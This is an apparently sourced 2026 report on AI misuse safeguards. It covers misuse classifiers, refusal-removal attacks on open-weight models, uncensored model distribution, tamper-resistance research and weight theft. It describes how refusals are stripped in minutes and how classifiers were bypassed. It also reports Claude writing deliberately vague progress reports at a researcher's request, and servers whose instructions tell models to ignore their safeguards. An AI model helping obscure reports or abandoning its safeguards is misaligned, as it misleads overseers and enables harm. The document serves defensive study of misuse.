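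Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, drafted a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The classifier did not block the request because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that suppresses the immune system. But knowing which genes suppress the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that effect. The request came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

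In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One researcher told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports to a national research programme. The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended. It is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and a new toxin may equally be developed into a painkiller or a weapon.

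Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot permit the benefits of such research while preventing its harms, because it cannot reliably identify a user's purpose. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on their institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse. This conclusion follows from the toxin cases, but such checks would not settle all of them. The people involved were working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, and their credentials might well have been genuine, so the developer would still have to decide which institutions to trust.

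The evidence for weapons work is weaker than some of the coverage suggested. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* wrote of "potential plots", but Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it does not sell access. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check its judgement of the rest without names and details.

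The cases are better evidence that state-supported scientists want American models and will go to some trouble to get them. They also suggest that openly stated malice is a poor measure of how dangerous a user is. Google reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. A filter should catch a request like that. Anthropic argues that people who state such a purpose are often unsophisticated, and that a capable weapons programme would look more like normal research. Some of the programme's scientists might not know its purpose, as was true of many in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

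None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Fable may be absent because it has stricter limits on biology, but the report also could not include misuse that nobody detected.

### Holding back new models

A developer can also delay a model's release until its safeguards are strong enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how it tests them. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*,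 2026).

Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Some news reports merged this delay with the hold on releases, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* treats them as separate decisions. The training delay gives staff time to work on security and the model's behaviour. The hold on releases has no fixed length and depends on how well Anthropic can detect and prevent misuse.

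The hold suggests that Anthropic does not expect the classifiers on its current models to be good enough for stronger ones. It is also costly for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out. But the hold is voluntary, and models already released remain available.

Its effect on misuse also depends on what other developers do. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker classifiers, offenders can switch to it, just as the chikungunya platform already used another model for requests that Claude refused. Amodei therefore wants regulators to have the power to stop any developer from releasing a model that fails safety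 requirements.

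## Removing safeguards from published models

A developer that hosts a model can close an account or repair a filter, but it cannot do either for copies that people download once it publishes the weights. Those people can remove the model's refusals in private, and many then share the altered version.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in its weights, so someone who wants answers about chemistry doesn't have to teach the model chemistry. They only have to change how it responds, much as the developer did, and run it without outside filters.

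A small part of a model's internal machinery also seems to determine whether it refuses a request. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues discovered this in 2024. Without that part, models became much more willing to answer.

Removing safeguards used to require an expert, but tools now automate it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes a Financial Times test in which reporters removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware. The developer of one removal tool said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice says that senior staff at leading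 labs used to do this work, and that it now takes a laptop costing about $400. Google told the Financial Times that the problem affects all open models.

### How 21 models stood up to tampering

Newspaper tests show that removal can work on a particular model. To find out how often it works, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models under the same rules in *TamperBench*. The team, from the University of Waterloo, the non-profit FAR.AI and several other institutions, subjected the models to nine kinds of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or the signals inside it as it runs. Two of the nine used only harmless training examples, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The team presented the results at a conference in South Korea in August 2026.

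An automated grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when the model complied and its answer was specific and convincing.

A model that complies with every request is of little use to an attacker if it has lost its knowledge. When the researchers put no limit on the damage, one kind of tampering cut the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. They therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, and counted only those that lowered the model's test score by no more than a tenth, so a model that started at 50% had to stay at 45% or above.

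Even with this limit, the researchers could push all 21 models to a harm score above 0.74. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no special protection against tampering reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also raised the scores, though by less. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

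The scores measure both how willing a model is to answer and how well it answers. After tampering, the Llama 3 models that Meta had trained to follow instructions usually scored higher than the raw versions. Both refused about equally often, but the trained versions gave better answers. Training that makes a model more useful to customers can also make it more useful to people who tamper with it.

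University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* overstates the standing of the 21 models by calling them leading. They had at most eight billion weights and came from only three families, and five were specially protected versions of the same Llama model. The researchers also ran early tests on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, and reached harm scores of 0.86 and 0.93. Size alone does not seem to protect a model, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are larger still.

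A convincing answer may also be wrong. The grader judged text, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In 2025, before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI looked more closely at how competent the model could become at harmful work. Its researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure compute budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could remove the model's refusals and then train it to do harmful work better.

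OpenAI easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining its general abilities. The researchers then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles like those used in competitions.

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

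The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model scored 0% unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that attackers could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing its model would add only a little to the help already available, and this contributed to its decision to publish.

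OpenAI did not give the other companies' models the same harmful training, so the comparison was uneven. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so OpenAI erred on the side of caution in deciding whether to publish it. But it also means the models already in circulation may have been more dangerous than the tests suggested.

OpenAI acknowledges another weakness in judging each release by what it adds, which is that small increases can add up to serious danger. Suppose a test score of 80 marks serious danger, the best open model scores 60, and every developer accepts a release that adds no more than two points. After ten releases, an open model could score 80 even though no single release added more than two points. OpenAI therefore advises developers to consider a model's absolute risk too. It also warned that even small open models might eventually reach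 its "High" risk level.

Open models improved a great deal at hacking within a year. The Chinese company Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic tested it on weaknesses in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had considered dangerous enough to restrict to trusted defenders, produced 56.

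Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered the weights, the model refused only a few percent of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and has a commercial interest in such findings. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had also ranked GLM-5.3 top among open-weight models for cyber ability. CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had put the previous version's cyber abilities level with those of a closed model only four months older.

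The full GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, so a lone offender could not run it on a laptop. A criminal group could rent that power, and there is also a smaller version. Anthropic had the smaller version combine two known flaws into a working attack, which took eight hours and cost about $20 at Zhipu's prices.

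### What happens after the upload

Most people who use an uncensored model download one that someone else has altered and that a third person has often made easier to run.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the model takes up less memory and fits on an ordinary computer.

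Altering and copying are mostly the work of different people. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. Some copiers take requests from users. The number of copies per original also varies widely between producers. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about two.

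The supply of models without safeguards grew quickly once people could alter a model by running a program. Producers published about 89 original altered models a month before a popular removal tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

All this copying makes deletion ineffective. Compressed copies run without the original, so if Hugging Face deletes it, they remain usable under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

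Suppose a site has a 90% chance of finding and deleting any one upload, independently of the others. If it hosts an original model and nine copies, it will delete all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Anyone with a surviving copy can also upload it again.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the model-sharing site Civitai banned thousands of image-generation models that imitated real people, users uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face no longer hosts an account that had made 936 compressed copies of uncensored language models, but 10a Labs says that further copies of these models persist elsewhere.

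Deletion can still make an altered model harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but offering altered models to everyone is different. Because so few accounts make most of the copies, acting against them would affect more of the supply than acting against the same number of producers. The effect might not last, since much of the copying is automated and other people could take it over.

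### What people build with the models

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators.

The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. They classed the other 75% as ambiguous and none as harmless, so a novelist's writing assistant would presumably have counted as ambiguous.

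An AI model sorted the applications by purpose, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, so the 25% is a rough estimate. It also doesn't measure how many people use the applications, and many may have hardly any users. The applications had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's form of bookmark, in total, or seven each on average.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the jump in altered models, and 10a Labs links it to a service that lets people install a model with a single command. If that is right, the use of uncensored models depends more on how easy they are to install than on how many exist, and one more altered model makes little difference unless someone makes it easy to install.

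### Why the counts differ

Published counts of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mainly because researchers and journalists have counted different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, counted 11,000 by tracing how models and datasets are related.

| Source | What the figure covers | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
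| 10a Labs | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and related datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models identified through their links to other models and data | 2025 | 11,000 |
| WXXI News | Models altered by one particular method | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models carrying any of three labels | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| The Irish Times | Models made with one tool, according to its developer | 2026 | Over 3,500 |

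An altered model published with three compressed copies counts as one original but four uploads. Such copies account for most of the gap between the two 10a Labs figures.

A search by label misses altered models that their makers did not label, and it picks up pages that only mention the term. When 10a Labs checked its search results, 30% were false matches. Counts from a live site also leave out anything already deleted.

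The growth is more certain than the totals. NPR compared its figure of over 6,000 with about 600 in 2024. Some of the increase may come from more people using the label, but 10a Labs found a similar acceleration from publication dates.

A model's label also doesn't guarantee that the alteration worked. An earlier study cited by 10a Labs found that uncensored models complied with only about 74% of unsafe requests.

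Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology platforms. The 6,500 labelled models are about 0.2% of that, but a user who knows the label can find them with one search.

### What hosting sites forbid

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly cover a model that answers every question, because removing refusals does not by itself show that the maker intended an attack.

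In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered other models advertised as unrestricted. Another account offered a version of GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left others up. If a rule depends on how a model is advertised, makers can easily avoid it by changing the description.

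Hugging Face has struggled to enforce even its clear rules. It forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that one user had posted more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures. Hugging Face had already removed some similar tools after earlier investigations. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) audited online demonstrations that let visitors run image models in a browser and found that only 3% showed any sign of moderation.

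GitHub prohibits direct support for attacks that are under way, but permits code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code also has educational value and helps the security community. It can host software that removes a model's refusals for the same reasons.

### Servers open to strangers

Some people can use a model running on somebody else's computer without downloading it. Popular software for running models at home accepts requests only from the same machine by default, but owners can open it to the internet, and many do so without requiring a password.

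For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the security firms SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Fewer were available at any one time, since 36% appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 appeared again and again and accounted for most of the activity.

Most of the servers ran ordinary models such as Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which may well still refuse harmful requests. But nobody checks the accounts or monitors the requests. A spammer can use such a server for free while its owner pays for the electricity, and the traffic may appear to come from an ordinary household. Nearly half of the servers also offered models that could use other software, so an intruder might be able to do more than generate text.

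At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards, but the researchers could see standing instructions on only some machines. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the instructions were visible for about a quarter of the models, and 7.5% of those visible could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed, and the share would be higher if any of the hidden instructions were also harmful.

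The survey also could not detect models that run on private computers without an internet connection. It measured the opportunity for misuse but not how often misuse occurred.

### What users want from uncensored models

The developer of one removal tool claims 13 million downloads of models made with it, but downloads do not measure harm either. One person may download several models or the same model several times, and most downloaders may never do anything illegal with them. Nobody can observe what they do, because the models run on their own machines. NPR found only scattered evidence of how people use the models, including people who said they had made pornography and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls.

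Many users have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security professionals need to examine malicious code and test their own defences, and Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help them find vulnerabilities. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. Safety researchers need such models too. OpenAI had to remove gpt-oss's refusals before it could measure the worst the model might do.

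Writers may want a model that will describe a murder or write an erotic scene, and some customers of hosted services complain that the services refuse harmless requests. Other people don't want to send medical notes or legal papers to a company. The developer of the removal tool also makes a political argument. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and thinks that power will become permanently entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

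These reasons call for different things. Privacy requires a model that runs on the user's own computer, but that model can keep its refusals. A novelist needs fewer refusals about violence and sex, and a security analyst needs fewer about hacking. Hardly any of these users need help with a biological weapon, yet the common methods of altering a model make it more willing to answer almost anything.

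Hunter also worries about the tone of altered models. Some cheerfully encourage a plan for a bomb, and that encouragement could affect an isolated person more than the information does. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

Arditi, whose research helped make the alterations possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for a way to let users adapt a model without removing all of its safeguards. That could work for the novelist and the security analyst, but it would not stop someone from removing the remaining refusals unless developers found safeguards that were much harder to remove.

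## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the model

Because refusals are easy to remove, some researchers are working on safeguards that would still hold after someone changes a model's weights. They call this property tamper resistance.

Safeguards can resist changes to a model only up to a point. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can only hope to make removing safeguards so burdensome that few people will do it.

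### What a defence has to achieve

A defence succeeds completely if restoring a dangerous ability takes an attacker nearly as many resources as training that ability from scratch, while the model keeps its ordinary abilities. No defence can raise the requirement further, because the attacker would then build a new model instead of altering this one. The model must keep its ordinary abilities because safety alone is easy to achieve. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a developer could overwrite the weights with random noise, which would make the model very hard to misuse but also useless.

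Tamirisa and colleagues devised a test for tamper resistance. The developer publishes a model that has a safety score and a score for general ability. An attacker with full access to the weights but limited compute tries to lower the safety score, for instance with 500 steps of fine-tuning. In each step, the training program adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high after many different strong attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues reported an average over their attacks, which makes the defence look stronger than it would against a real attacker, who can pick whichever attack works best.

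A model's safety score before an attack is a poor predictor of its score afterwards. Suppose two models both do no better than guessing on questions about dangerous viruses. One may never have learned the subject, while the other learned it and was then trained not to show it. "Unlearning" is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

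*Deep Ignorance* directly compared models protected by filtering the training data with models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons soon undid the protection from circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models no new knowledge of the forbidden subject.

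### Leaving dangerous material out of training

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others.

The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms typical of the subject, such as "pathogen". A small AI model could then read the documents flagged by this search and keep the harmless ones. For the main phase of training, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

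The team tested the models' knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% right, so the team dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the models had to rate each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

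The hostile fine-tuning that followed ran for 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens of text about the subject filtered out of the models' training data. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with earlier defences. They also did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

This is the best published result for tamper resistance in biology, but it was tested against a small attack. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little extra.

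They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and real weapons material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much text an attacker needs or how good it has to be. Later attackers could also save a lot of money by reusing text that the first one collected.

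Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information with the question. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summaries. Circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences the team tested withstood fine-tuning and outside information together.

A filtered model with a search engine could look up much of what it never learned. The researchers reply that people could do the same search themselves, so the model would provide little uplift. That is fair for a fact on a single page, but less so for a project that requires finding and combining dozens of papers. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They know of no test of whether a large model that is ignorant of a field also searches it less well.

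When other researchers filtered out toxic text instead, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive or compliant from almost anything. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering could work for computer security, and report that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective even in biology.

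Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an experiment that removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and trained models over a hundredfold range of compute. The effect of filtering grew with scale. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained on filtered text needed about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered one on the unwanted subject.

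An attacker would train the model on the text the developer had left out, so the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how much harder an attack would be. The filtered models were ten times as robust to that kind of fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

### Training a model to resist later changes

Filtering training data cannot help an existing model unless the developer retrains it from scratch. A second group of methods makes a finished model more resistant to tampering by simulating the attack during further training.

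Tamirisa and colleagues started with a model that had an ordinary safeguard. Their program simulated an attack on it by fine-tuning, measured how far the attack had succeeded, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeated this many times with different attacks. Throughout, the training minimised a sum of two penalties:

a × (attacker's success after the simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

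The developer chooses a and b. A larger a favours resistance, and a larger b protects the model's usefulness.

With one measure of the attacker's success, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. With another, the disruption eventually lasted for the whole attack. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, in tests with up to 26 attacks, and did far better than 12 earlier methods.

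Independent researchers have since undone this defence and others like it with modest effort, and the defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Casper and colleagues suggest that such methods train models against too few kinds of attack, and that more variety might produce broader resistance. Another possible explanation, they say, is that no training applied to a finished model can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

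### Making an altered model unreliable

A developer could also make a model's answers untrustworthy once attackers have removed its refusals. O'Brien's team tried a related approach, adding false documents about biology to the training text. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false documents familiarised them with the subject.

In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft had more success with a different method. He trained models to behave almost normally until someone removes their refusals. After that, they answer harmful requests fluently but often get a critical detail wrong. He doesn't claim that every answer will be wrong, but if many are and nothing shows which ones, an attacker has to check them all. In chemistry or biology, that takes time and materials.

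He tested eight models on requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After he removed the refusals from these seven, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written. The altered models without the defence also made such mistakes, so the fairest measure is the difference between the two rates, which ranged from 27 to 84 percentage points for the seven models. In the eighth, only 20% of answers were fatally flawed.

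An attacker can also ask the same question many times and combine the answers. This worked much better on some models than on others.

| Altered model | Fatally flawed answers without the defence | Fatally flawed answers with the defence | Requests for which repeated answers yielded a fully usable procedure despite the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
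| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 62.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | No valid measurement |

The percentages in the last column come from only 24 requests per model, so 8.3% is two requests and 62.5% is fifteen. Even so, the defence offers little protection on Qwen3.5-27B against a patient attacker.

An attacker can weaken the defence further with information from outside the model. When Russinovich fine-tuned the altered Qwen3-14B on answers from another uncensored model, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. The retrained model still gave fewer correct details than an altered model that had never had the defence. An attacker who already has a good uncensored model may not need this one.

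The size of the effect is uncertain because an AI model judged the answers. A specialist in chemical and biological weapons reviewed a sample without knowing the model's verdicts. The specialist confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the model had identified, but also found flaws in many answers it had passed. Adjusting for this review cut the estimated benefit roughly in half.

The defence also works only if it is in place when a model is first released, since attackers can otherwise use the undefended copy. It doesn't stop jailbreaks, because they don't change the weights.

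The wrong answers this defence produces can also be dangerous, because a changed quantity or temperature may injure the person who tries a procedure as well as ruin it. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have made the hazard worse, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. The errors also spread to procedures in other harmful subjects. People who download uncensored models for legitimate reasons could receive confident falsehoods without knowing that the model had this defence. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and he thinks a release would need a public warning.

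### What a hundredfold increase in cost would achieve

Most defences fall far short of the ideal but may still raise an attacker's costs. Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $200 today, a new defence raises this to $20,000, and training an equally capable model from scratch costs $50 million. These figures and the budgets below are invented.

| Attacker and budget | Removal at $200 | Removal at $20,000 | Training from scratch at $50 million |
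|---|---|---|---|
| Lone offender, $1,000 | 20% of budget | 20 times the budget | 50,000 times the budget |
| Criminal group, $200,000 | 0.1% of budget | 10% of budget | 250 times the budget |
| State, $100 million | 0.0002% of budget | 0.02% of budget | 50% of budget |

The defence makes removing the safeguards too expensive for a lone offender. A criminal group can still afford it, but will pay only if it expects to earn more than $20,000 from the altered model. The added cost would hardly matter to a state.

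However, only one attacker has to pay to alter the model. The criminal group could recover its $20,000 by selling the altered model to 2,000 customers for $10 each, and the lone offender could be one of them. If an enthusiast with money to spare posted an altered version for free, the lone offender would pay nothing. The defence would then only have delayed misuse from the model's release until the first altered upload. That delay may help people who are repairing software or preparing for an outbreak.

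Attackers can also choose another model. If an equally capable model without the defence still costs $200 to alter, they will use it instead, and the hundredfold increase achieves almost nothing. A tamper-resistant model therefore helps most when it is well ahead of other open-weight models, or when their developers adopt similar defences.

In this example, the $20,000 cost of removing the safeguards is still only 0.04% of the cost of training from scratch. To succeed completely, a defence would have to raise the cost of removal 250,000-fold.

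The type of resource an attacker needs more of also matters. A tiny compute bill may still be small after a hundredfold increase. But needing expert knowledge or rare data could stop even a well-funded group, at least until someone shares the data.

### How to test a claim of tamper resistance

Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can use many examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Casper and colleagues still regard the gap as a warning about self-reported results.

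The inventors of a defence may be worse at breaking it than a rival would be. The result of an attack also depends heavily on its settings and training data, so a defence can look strong because the tester chose them badly. Besides fine-tuning models, people also compress them, merge them and train new models on their answers, and researchers have rarely tested defences against deliberate attacks of these kinds.

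Casper and colleagues want common tests that cover many kinds of change to a model and record how much data, compute and human effort an attack takes. Counting training steps alone can be misleading, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt that anyone yet knows whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. It is also unclear whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text, and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering of their training data.

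O'Brien and Casper led both this review and the work on *Deep Ignorance*, so the review's favourable view of filtering is not fully independent.

Russinovich tested his own defence, but parts of his procedure are worth copying. He attacked undefended versions of the same models for comparison and prepared a new attack for each defended model. When an attack failed to remove the refusals, he looked for a stronger one instead of concluding that the defence had worked.

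His results also show why testers have to check whether answers are correct. A program that measured only compliance would have rated the attacks on his defended models almost 100% successful. The grader that Hossain and colleagues used could probably have made the same mistake.

Convincing evidence of tamper resistance would have to come from attacks by skilled outsiders who have the full weights, a realistic budget and a reason to succeed, such as a large reward. They would need to know how the defence works, since real attackers could read about it. They should also be allowed to use search engines, other models and any data they can find.

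The most informative result would be a curve showing how much of the dangerous ability attackers recover as they spend more. The testers could compare it with the same curve for an undefended copy and with the cost of training a model from scratch. The defence would have failed if the attackers recovered the ability for $500, however many steps that took. If they spent millions and recovered little, the developer would have a strong case, as long as the model was still good at everything else. Failed attacks can't rule out a better one, so outsiders would have to repeat the test as methods improve.

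The test should also use a model that people would want to misuse. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Few developers have reported tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it. Only OpenAI described what happened when it tried to make its own model, gpt-oss, dangerous.

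## Stealing a closed model or copying its abilities

A developer that never publishes its model's weights has less need for tamper resistance, because outsiders have no file to alter. But outsiders can still steal the weights, or copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

Good security can stop a thief. It does much less against distillation, because the copier uses the same service as paying customers.

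### What a thief needs

The standard work on stealing weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to reach the weights or get closer to them. Some are ordinary, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribing staff, getting an accomplice hired, picking up the signals that computers give off, and an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly not against AI companies. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives a stranger full control of a device.

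To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together). RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. In 2024, it estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level to match each group. Every level includes the protections of the levels below it.

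| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Regular software updates, multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, encryption whenever the weights move, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups with good resources, dishonest employees | Few people with access, sensitive actions that need several people's approval, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, tests by elite outside teams |
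| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware that shields the weights while chips use them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation, and some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

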